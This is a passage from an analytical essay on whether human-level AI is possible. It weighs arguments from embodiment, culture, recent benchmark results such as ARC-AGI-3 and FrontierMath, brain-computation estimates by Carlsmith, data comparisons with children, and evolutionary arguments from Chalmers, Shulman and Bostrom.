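Some of what a body teaches may be hard to put into words. *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) asks whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. If you have handled all three, you can easily see that it is like a baseball for throwing and like a banana for eating. The paper argues that much human knowledge of this kind is intuitive and perhaps impossible to communicate in language, yet necessary for understanding language. It recommends that language researchers use robots and simulated homes.

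Simulated practice can carry over to the real world. In 2018 OpenAI trained a program entirely in simulation to turn a block around in the fingers of a robot hand. The researchers kept changing features of the simulation, such as the friction and the size of the block, so that the program could not rely on any one version of the physics. After about a hundred years of simulated practice, which took the computers a couple of days, the program could perform this one skill with a real robot hand.

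A simulated body can therefore supply at least some of what a physical body does, though how much depends on the simulator. Rigid blocks are fairly easy to model, wet laundry is harder, and other people are the hardest of all, because a simulated parent who could answer a child's questions would already need the intelligence that the simulation was meant to produce. Engineers who want a machine to learn from people as a child does would have to use real people, or records of them.

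### Learning from other people

A child born with a healthy body but with nobody to learn from could do little. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe most of their advantage over other animals to what they learn from one another, because skills build up over generations. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills then made their own, but they left out steps that make the fern safe to live on, and wasted away while eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

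The Yandruwandha didn't need to know any chemistry to prepare nardoo properly. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post about AI, describes cultural evolution as ordinary learning with copying added, so that what a person has learned can survive their death.

In a 2017 essay on machine intelligence, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes the body, the surroundings, other people and culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes, and he cites feral children, who he says cannot learn language even after they return to society. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

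The evidence from feral children is poor because there are few cases, the records are often bad, and some of the children may have had disabilities before they were abandoned or lost. MIRI's reply, which applies even if Chollet is right about them, is that human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could do without them. Similarly, the part of the brain that handles vision develops badly without light, but if many of our ancestors had spent their childhoods in the dark, evolution might have found another way to set it up. So something that human brains evolved to need may not be necessary for intelligence in general.

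Humans also had to develop culture without outside teachers. As MIRI puts it, "we didn't learn from aliens." Deaf children in Nicaragua did something similar on a small scale after new schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s. Most of them had only home-made gestures, and their teachers knew no sign language, but over the following years the children created one. Because they had each other, this isn't evidence that a solitary mind could have done it.

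MIRI's favourite example of learning without culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human players of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without using any records of human games. MIRI sees no sharp line between this and learning to reason or do science. At least one important difference is that a computer can play a game of Go in seconds and can always determine who won, whereas someone eventually has to take a new medicine to find out whether it works.

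But a machine doesn't have to invent everything for itself, because people have written so much down, and knowledge like the nardoo recipe takes only a few lines to record. A machine can take in a library far faster than a child can, and engineers can copy what it has learned into another machine, as is already the case with language models.

Some parts of culture are harder to pass on in writing. Collins notes that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it. Customs also change, and people pick them up from one another without noticing. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) claimed that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test without being embedded in social life, and that nobody knew how to embed one. By his account, a machine would need at most a minimal body if people talked to it and corrected it for long enough.

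If Chollet and Henrich are right about people, engineers have to give a machine a culture as well as a good design. Chollet still expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, but he objects to the idea that a single machine could get there by improving its own design.

### If the body has to be alive

If general intelligence needs a body or a culture, it would be harder to build but not impossible, because engineers can provide robots, simulations, libraries and social interaction. But if the body has to be alive, no ordinary computer or steel robot can have general intelligence, however good its sensors are.

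Some enactivists base this claim on *autopoiesis*, a term that Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana used for a system that keeps producing itself. The standard example is a cell, whose chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together. Jaeger and colleagues start from much the same idea when they argue that only living things, which have something at stake, can work out what is relevant.

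The human example cannot settle whether intelligence requires being alive, because every intelligent person has also been alive. Everything that flew under its own power was alive until people built flying machines, which showed that flight doesn't require life. To find out whether thinking does, one would have to identify something that self-maintenance contributes to solving problems and that no machine could get in another way.

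Intensive care offers a partial test of whether intelligence depends on a body that keeps itself alive. Machines can take over a patient's breathing, feeding and kidney function without any obvious loss of verbal ability, and if she is awake she can still do a crossword. Her neurons still maintain themselves, though, so an enactivist could argue that the essential part of life is inside the cells.

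An enactivist who claims that intelligence requires life would still have to say what goes wrong in a machine that isn't alive. If the machine would fail at certain problems, researchers can test machines on those problems, and the claim is false if one solves them. If the machine would solve every problem but nothing would matter to it, it would still count as human-level AI. And if intelligence does require life, engineers could try to build an artificial organism.

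## Existing AI systems as a second example

The argument so far has relied on one example of general intelligence, the brain, and on a premise about what brains and computers have in common. Computers that already do some of a brain's work are a second example, and they don't require that premise. Anything that has been done is possible, so if a computer has proved a theorem, then a computer can prove a theorem, however little it resembles a brain.

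The rule still covers only what the machine has done. To conclude that a future program could do something no program has done yet, you have to reason from similar cases again, though a program is usually a better guide to another program than a brain is. So it matters what today's systems can do and how they learned to do it.

### Games without instructions

Large language models learn from an enormous amount of text by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Developers then usually train them further, for example on problems whose answers a computer can check. If a model was trained on the answers to an exam, a high score on that exam is weak evidence of its ability.

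The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed a test to get around this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small computer games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and the game waits for each move. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and get through a series of levels that build on one another. The designers left out words, numbers and pictures of familiar objects, and keep most of the games private.

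A program's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The foundation divides the human count by the program's and squares the result, so a program that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1% for that level. The foundation also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it.

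When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. It used the foundation's Standard *harness*, the software through which a model sees the game and sends its moves, and could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored as high as 99.9%. It also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

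The lower figure is the one to compare with other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored using the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness affects scores. For a comparison with people, though, the higher figure seems at least as fair, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

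At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on it as the model that brought AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize does not claim this, because its games are closed-ended and much simpler than the real world.

The result does bear on Jaeger and colleagues' argument that algorithms can solve only problems that someone has already defined. Astra had to work out the aim of each game. But somebody had written that aim into the game, and the foundation tells models in its standard instructions that they are playing a game and should try to win. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can notice that the game no longer matters, as the sudoku player who smells smoke must.

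### Mathematics and longer tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it with 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% for the model. The model was tested on a corrected version with 43 problems, which Epoch issued in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correcting a wrong answer key can raise a score, but it could hardly explain a rise this large.

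The problems in such a set have known answers. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. If the proof is right, it could not have been in the training data.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It then measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

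METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires enough tasks that are too hard for the model. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two-day job, because METR mostly uses software tasks that a computer can score.

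### Where they fall short

Game players can see when they have finished a level, but researchers have no such clear sign that a result is worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own researchers rejected both results. This is only two cases, and Astra came out later. Still, the failure fits a pattern described in *ARC-AGI-3*, in which models reason well where they already know the subject and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that models now need less prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that they can do without exact feedback, because those games provide it.

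Robots must react to events as they happen, such as a cup falling, whereas ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player's next move. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots had to do fifty household chores, such as tidying and cooking. The winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. That result is older than most of the others here, and robots may have improved since, but we can't infer from the mathematics scores whether they have.

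People often call this uneven pattern *jagged intelligence*. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who in 2023 compared ChatGPT to a space alien that could suddenly talk to us and asked what kind of intelligence it had if it wasn't human. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary even among people, so concluding from one failed task that a model has no intelligence wrongly treats thinking as all or nothing.

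### Has AI already reached human level?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, sorts the evidence into tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first tier is literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the models have reached the first two. As one piece of evidence, judges in a 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they correctly identified the actual humans.

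Chen and colleagues' main principle is that machines should face the same standard as people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They don't think a model's false statements disqualify it, since people have false memories too. They also don't object that models mostly wait for a request, since the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked a question.

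Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that their definition shifts. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve a body, they call the objection an anthropocentric bias. Comparing a model with one person at a time also sets a lower standard than the usual one for human-level AI, because no individual can do everything.

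In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues confuse test scores with real-world flexibility. Developers can train models for the tests, and two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. The paper describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently withheld judgment while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a difference in behaviour, so it should worry even someone who cares only about performance.

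Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite analyses from 2023 to show how little of a typical job AI can do, and 2023 is a long time ago for language models. At least for software, METR's figures also cast doubt on their claim that models struggle with long tasks.

In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that we can already explain language models' behaviour sufficiently as token prediction optimised by training. He thinks that establishing artificial general intelligence would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. But any machine whose mechanism engineers completely understood would fail this test, however well it performed. Brains presumably have a mechanism too, and people wouldn't become less intelligent if neuroscientists fully described it.

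The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of this objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He says you can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but not if you know that people have spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine built to produce them. This seems right about whether a machine is like a person inside, but the existence proof concerns only what the machine can do.

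Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing's day. Anyone who rejects functionalism will find the test results irrelevant, as Searle would have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another kind of evidence, which comes from looking inside a model to see what information it encodes and how it uses that information. Researchers can now do this, and it may eventually tell us more than further tests would.

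### What the machines add to the argument

The existence proof doesn't depend on whether any system built so far counts as AGI. Silicon chips can already hold a conversation, write working software, solve very hard mathematics problems and discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. People have said that some of these things needed a living brain. For each of these abilities, step 3 of the argument no longer rests on a comparison with neurons.

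*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a defence of Landgrebe and Smith's case, maintains that AGI is impossible and criticises treating rising test scores as a sign that it is approaching. The scores don't refute this view, because the abilities machines still lack could be the impossible ones. But the list of those abilities keeps getting shorter, and each time a machine does something new, the sceptic has to say that the task never required general intelligence. It would help if sceptics specified in advance which tasks do require it.

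The models also learned most of this without a body, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can become intelligent without one. Someone who believes that claim can reasonably reply that the models learned from text written by people who had bodies.

### Learning from what people wrote

The main limit of the second example is that language models learn from recorded human thought. They show that a machine can do certain kinds of thinking after learning from that record, but not that it could do so without it. Similarly, someone who learned to cook entirely from recipes can certainly cook, but her dinners don't show that anyone could have written the recipes without tasting food.

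This may hardly matter to an engineer on Earth, because the library exists, but it matters more if you want to know whether a machine can go beyond what people have written about. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports growing evidence that models can generalise beyond their training data, but it is often difficult to tell whether they have. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of its puzzles, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning that each number stood for a colour. The model's reasoning still used the correct colours, so it had probably seen many such puzzles in training. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make this less likely, although a developer could still train a model on large numbers of similar games.

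AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, didn't depend on human examples in this way. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2018) describes how it started with only the rules of each game and a randomly initialized neural network. For any position, the network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search used these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the winner of each game. A better network made the search better, which produced better games to learn from.

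AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its skill did not come from copying people. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

But AlphaZero, like AlphaGo Zero, practised only on games with exact rules and clear results. Each game also needed its own trained network, and the one that plays chess can't play Go or read text. Humanity had no outside teachers either, and it worked out language, mathematics and chess itself, which is broader than anything a machine has yet done from scratch.

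## How much energy, computation and data a brain needs

Human brains prove that general intelligence is possible and that the energy, computation and data a brain uses are enough to produce it, at least in a brain. Similarly, if somebody has driven from London to Edinburgh on forty litres of petrol, then forty litres is enough for that drive in that car.

A brain doesn't need very much energy, computation or data. It weighs between one and two kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a count of about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four and takes two bits to store, so the genetic instructions for a whole person would fit in less than a gigabyte. The brain then needs a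 few decades of experience. In a billion seconds (about 32 years), it uses some 5,600 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as a typical British home uses in two years.

These figures show what is enough for a brain made of neurons. To draw conclusions about computer chips from them, we also need a premise about how much work neurons do and what a chip would need to do the same work.

### Carlsmith's estimate

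Joseph Carlsmith tried to supply that premise for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He measured computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He assumed that a powerful enough computer could do these tasks, so his answer isn't evidence that it could.

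Joe Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for a 2020 Open Philanthropy report on how much computation it takes to match the human brain. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

Carlsmith relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. He goes through the numbers in a shorter article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020):

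1. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals arrive at synapses every second.
3. Calculating a signal's effect on the next neuron takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, which makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
4. Calculating when each of about 10^11 neurons fires takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which also makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

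He thinks the computation needed for learning plausibly fits in the same range. He also considered the drifting chemicals and other signals that Cao, one of the experts he consulted, emphasises. He accepts that these signals may matter but doubts that they add much to the total, mainly because most are slower or less precise than ordinary firing. For example, if a chemical takes seconds to spread, a program doesn't have to recalculate its position a thousand times a second.

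His other methods gave a wide spread of answers:

| Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Neural networks that classify images, compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Speed of communication within the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

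The three middle rows use the functional method, which estimates the computation a program needs to do roughly the same job as one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. For example, an image classifier that handles ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, needs some 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into classifying pictures, and how much more computation a program would need to match people at it. He calls these guesses "very made-up". The last row comes from the research group AI Impacts, and Carlsmith did not check it. He also looked at the least energy physics requires to erase information, which suggests a ceiling of around 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s for a brain using 20 watts, though not a strict one.

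### How wrong the estimate could be

Neuroscientists can't yet record all the signals that a neuron receives in a living animal, so they don't know how complicated a model of a neuron has to be. Some researchers have trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron in great detail. If every neuron needed a model like that, modeling the whole brain could take about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure.

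Better recordings of the brain might not settle how much biological detail a model of it needs. As Carlsmith recounts, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulation of an old microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information. Experts therefore tend to rely on default assumptions. Some assume a simple model is enough unless evidence shows it needs more detail, while others assume all the biology matters unless evidence shows they can leave some out.

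The estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith uses a comparison with a bridge to explain why his figure isn't a minimum. If the only bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, but somebody might build one with half as many. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program might not need to model each one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for thinking his range too high more convincing than the reasons for thinking it too low.

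Simulating a brain takes memory as well as FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

If 10^15 FLOP/s is about right, computers passed the brain in raw speed some time ago. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about that many operations a second at the low precision typical of AI. Epoch AI lists a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 of these chips, or 700,000 brains by Carlsmith's central figure. But the site has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, or nearly 1,600 watts for each brain's worth of computation. That is almost 80 times what a brain uses, and Thagard would expect silicon to need more energy than a brain.

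### A lifetime of computation

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would do roughly 10^24 FLOP of computation in its first 32 years (about a billion seconds), including during sleep.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview was for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times the lifetime figure. Other companies may have since used more without publishing enough for anyone to tell. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI often estimates the computation from the model's test scores. In trials on models of known size, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that would matter little compared with a factor of 500.

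Carlsmith's uncertainty matters much more. The top of his main range, 10^17 FLOP/s, gives a lifetime total of 10^26 FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used. But at 10^21 FLOP/s, the total would be 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as Grok 4 used.

If the central estimate is right, AI no longer lacks computing power, as it did when Moravec thought computers were a million times too weak. If a machine still needs far more computation than a person to learn the same thing, it might be using a worse method, or the person might have had a head start from evolution. The comparison also favours people a little, because a language model learns more facts, in more languages, than any person does.

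Adding computation and data is not always the best way to improve a model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 received more initial training data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made.

### A lifetime of words

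The gap in data is much larger. Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the number of words they encounter by age 13 at fewer than 100 million, while *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives an average of about 350 million for a person of college age.

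The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, about 70,000 times as many as the student has encountered. Reading them at 250 words a minute without stopping would take about 190,000 years.

DeepSeek's model used much less computation than this suggests. Only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, are active for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token, or about 10^25 FLOP for the main stage. That is only ten times the brain's lifetime figure, so by these estimates a brain does several thousand times more computation than the model for each word it processes. Most of the brain's computation is for things like seeing and walking, but perhaps people need less data partly because they do more computation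 on it.

A child also gets more information with each word than a language model does. The child usually hears the word from someone who is looking at something, wants something and will answer back, whereas the model gets only text. This probably explains some of the gap in how many words they need. But Helen Keller learned English without sight or hearing, so rich visual and auditory input can't be essential.

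Children also get better at learning words as they grow. Frank compares each word to a bucket that gains a drop every time the child hears the word. She starts to say the word once the bucket is full. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to *t*^κ, where *t* is her age. If every drop were the same size, κ would be 1, and doubling her age would only double the odds.

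Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He found average values of κ from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 11, a word with odds of 1 to 1,000 at twelve months would reach about 2 to 1 at twenty-four months. He then trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed close to 1, so the drops did not get bigger.

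Part of the children's acceleration may come from their brains maturing at that age, and part from learning to pronounce words, since parents reported what their children said. But children also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words, and a machine might learn to do the same.

### People as proof of a better way to learn

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, thinks current AI is missing some basic principle of learning. In an interview Patel published in November 2025 as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career.

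He thinks machines can probably be made to learn like the second student, and calls people's ability to do so "a proof that it can be done". He has ideas about the principle but would not discuss them in public. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that making current systems larger will keep improving them, but "something important" will still be missing.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, draws a similar conclusion. He thinks most of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life, while a smaller part that evolution wired in advance supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity. If he is right, people learn everything from gossip to rocket science with one fairly compact method, which somebody could write as a program.

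People learn without trillions of words, so general intelligence doesn't require that many. But a chip might not be able to learn from as few words as a person does, since that again depends on whether chips can do what neurons do. Sutskever himself mentions that neurons might do more computation than most people think, in which case matching them would be harder.

Machines may also have narrowed the gap since the interview. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency at the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that a trained model can learn at least some new things quickly. But it can do so only after training on far more text than any person could read, and Sutskever's argument still applies to that training.

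### What evolution had already supplied

Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which it could hardly have learned by trial and error so quickly. A language model begins as a network of random numbers, so its training has to make up for the lack of both an evolutionary history and a childhood. Comparing that training with childhood alone gives childhood learning credit for what evolution contributed. The lifetime figure also leaves out the computation that evolution used.

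Sutskever partly accepts this. He thinks evolution gave people a lot of help with seeing, hearing and moving, because their ancestors needed to do these things for hundreds of millions of years. But their distant ancestors did not write software, so he takes people's ability to learn mathematics and programming as a sign that they are better learners. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because programming might rely on much older abilities, such as planning a route or following what someone means, and most people who are good at mathematics have had years of lessons.

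The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could have built into the brain. The genome holds about 6 billion bits, and a brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so even if the whole genome were about the brain, there would be at most one bit for every 16,000 synapses. Evolution therefore can't have passed on a finished network the way a company copies a trained model. The genome is more like the short program that sets up a network and trains it. It can specify how to lay out the brain, how synapses should change with experience and what a baby should find interesting, but not much detailed knowledge.

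If so, evolution's head start is largely a good way to learn, and Sutskever and Byrnes say that such a way exists. The genome could also hold a few well-chosen assumptions about the world, which might let a child learn from far less data. Sutskever describes evolution's contribution as "a small amount of the most useful information possible".

The size of the genome limits how much engineers would have to write down, but even a short program can be very hard to find.

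## What evolution shows about finding intelligence by search

Evolution found the program for a human brain without looking for it. Chalmers bases his other argument for human-level AI on this fact:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supports premise 2 with the familiar point that people have foresight and evolution doesn't. He adds that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or enormous luck. To make the dispute clearer, he rewrites both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and counts extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. Anyone who thinks evolution was that lucky now has to reject premise 1, which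 makes premise 2 easier to accept.

Premise 2 still isn't obvious. The collision of two continents produced the Himalayas mechanically and without miracles, but people won't be able to build a mountain range any time soon. Foresight helps a great deal with finding a good design but little with building mountains, where most of the work is moving rock. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on evolution's work having been mostly a search for a design.

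In 2012 Chalmers replied to Arkady Plotnitsky, a critic who thought that evolution might be too complex to reproduce. He argued that people need only run a process similar enough to evolution to produce an intelligent system, without repeating the history of life. He had no proof that this was feasible within centuries, but said he would be surprised if it weren't. He still gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, behind the argument from brain emulation.

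### Two arguments from evolution

There are two ways to get from evolution to engineering, and Shulman and Bostrom separate them. In the *argument from problem difficulty*, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is not too hard:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
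4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the next two with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the searching that natural selection did to produce us. On this view, engineers could then run an artificial version of evolution and get similar results, including human-level intelligence.

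"Not hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life end up with intelligence. Premise 2 of both arguments would be false if intelligence had evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck.

Shulman and Bostrom worry that the argument from problem difficulty begs the question at premise 3, which assumes that engineers can do whatever is easy for evolution. One could defend the premise by saying that engineers are clever and keep getting better at solving problems, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. And someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evidence from evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search.

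Evolution has produced things that engineers can't. An acorn, for example, can turn air, water and a little soil into an oak tree that makes more acorns, and nobody knows how to build an acorn from scratch. Engineers have also made things that evolution hasn't, such as radios and spacecraft that can reach the moon. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence that intelligence is one of the things engineers can build. The best evidence is probably the progress they have already made with AI, but an argument that relies on that progress is mostly no longer an argument from evolution.

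### The cost of running evolution again

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies less on human cleverness, because nobody has to understand why the programs they find work. A *genetic algorithm* starts with a population of random programs and scores each one on a test, using a rule called the *fitness function*. It discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, often mixing parts of two programs, and scores the new generation.

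The scoring is usually the expensive part. To find out how intelligent an artificial animal is, the computer may have to simulate its brain while it grows, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimate how many neurons the computer would have to simulate, rather than how many animals:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons. This is deliberately generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand.
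2. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25 neurons. People hardly affect the total. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.
3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer has to run 10^9 times faster than real life.
4. Simulating one neuron in real time takes between 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

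The widest range in this list is for the computing power needed to simulate a neuron. Very simple models need about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and models that treat groups of neurons as single units need up to a thousand times less. A standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s, and one that also divides the cell into many compartments can need 10,000 times more.

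Multiplying the numbers gives the computing speed required:

- **Lowest:** 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 1 FLOP/s = 10^34 FLOP/s
- **Highest:** 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × 10^10 FLOP/s = 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom's paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches this calculation, but the lower end is a thousand times too low for its stated inputs. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP per second.

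The mistake doesn't undermine their conclusion that even another century of Moore's law would leave computers too slow. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do about 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century brings about fifteen tenfold improvements, roughly enough to reach 10^31 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^34 would take another twenty years.

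Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The "anchors" are quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation it takes to develop transformative AI (TAI). According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck in AI progress. Her largest anchor was the computation done by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP in total. The corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 10^34 FLOP/s for a year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds), comes to 3 × 10^41 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's figure.

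Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4, so nobody is close to being able to rerun evolution by simulating every neuron.

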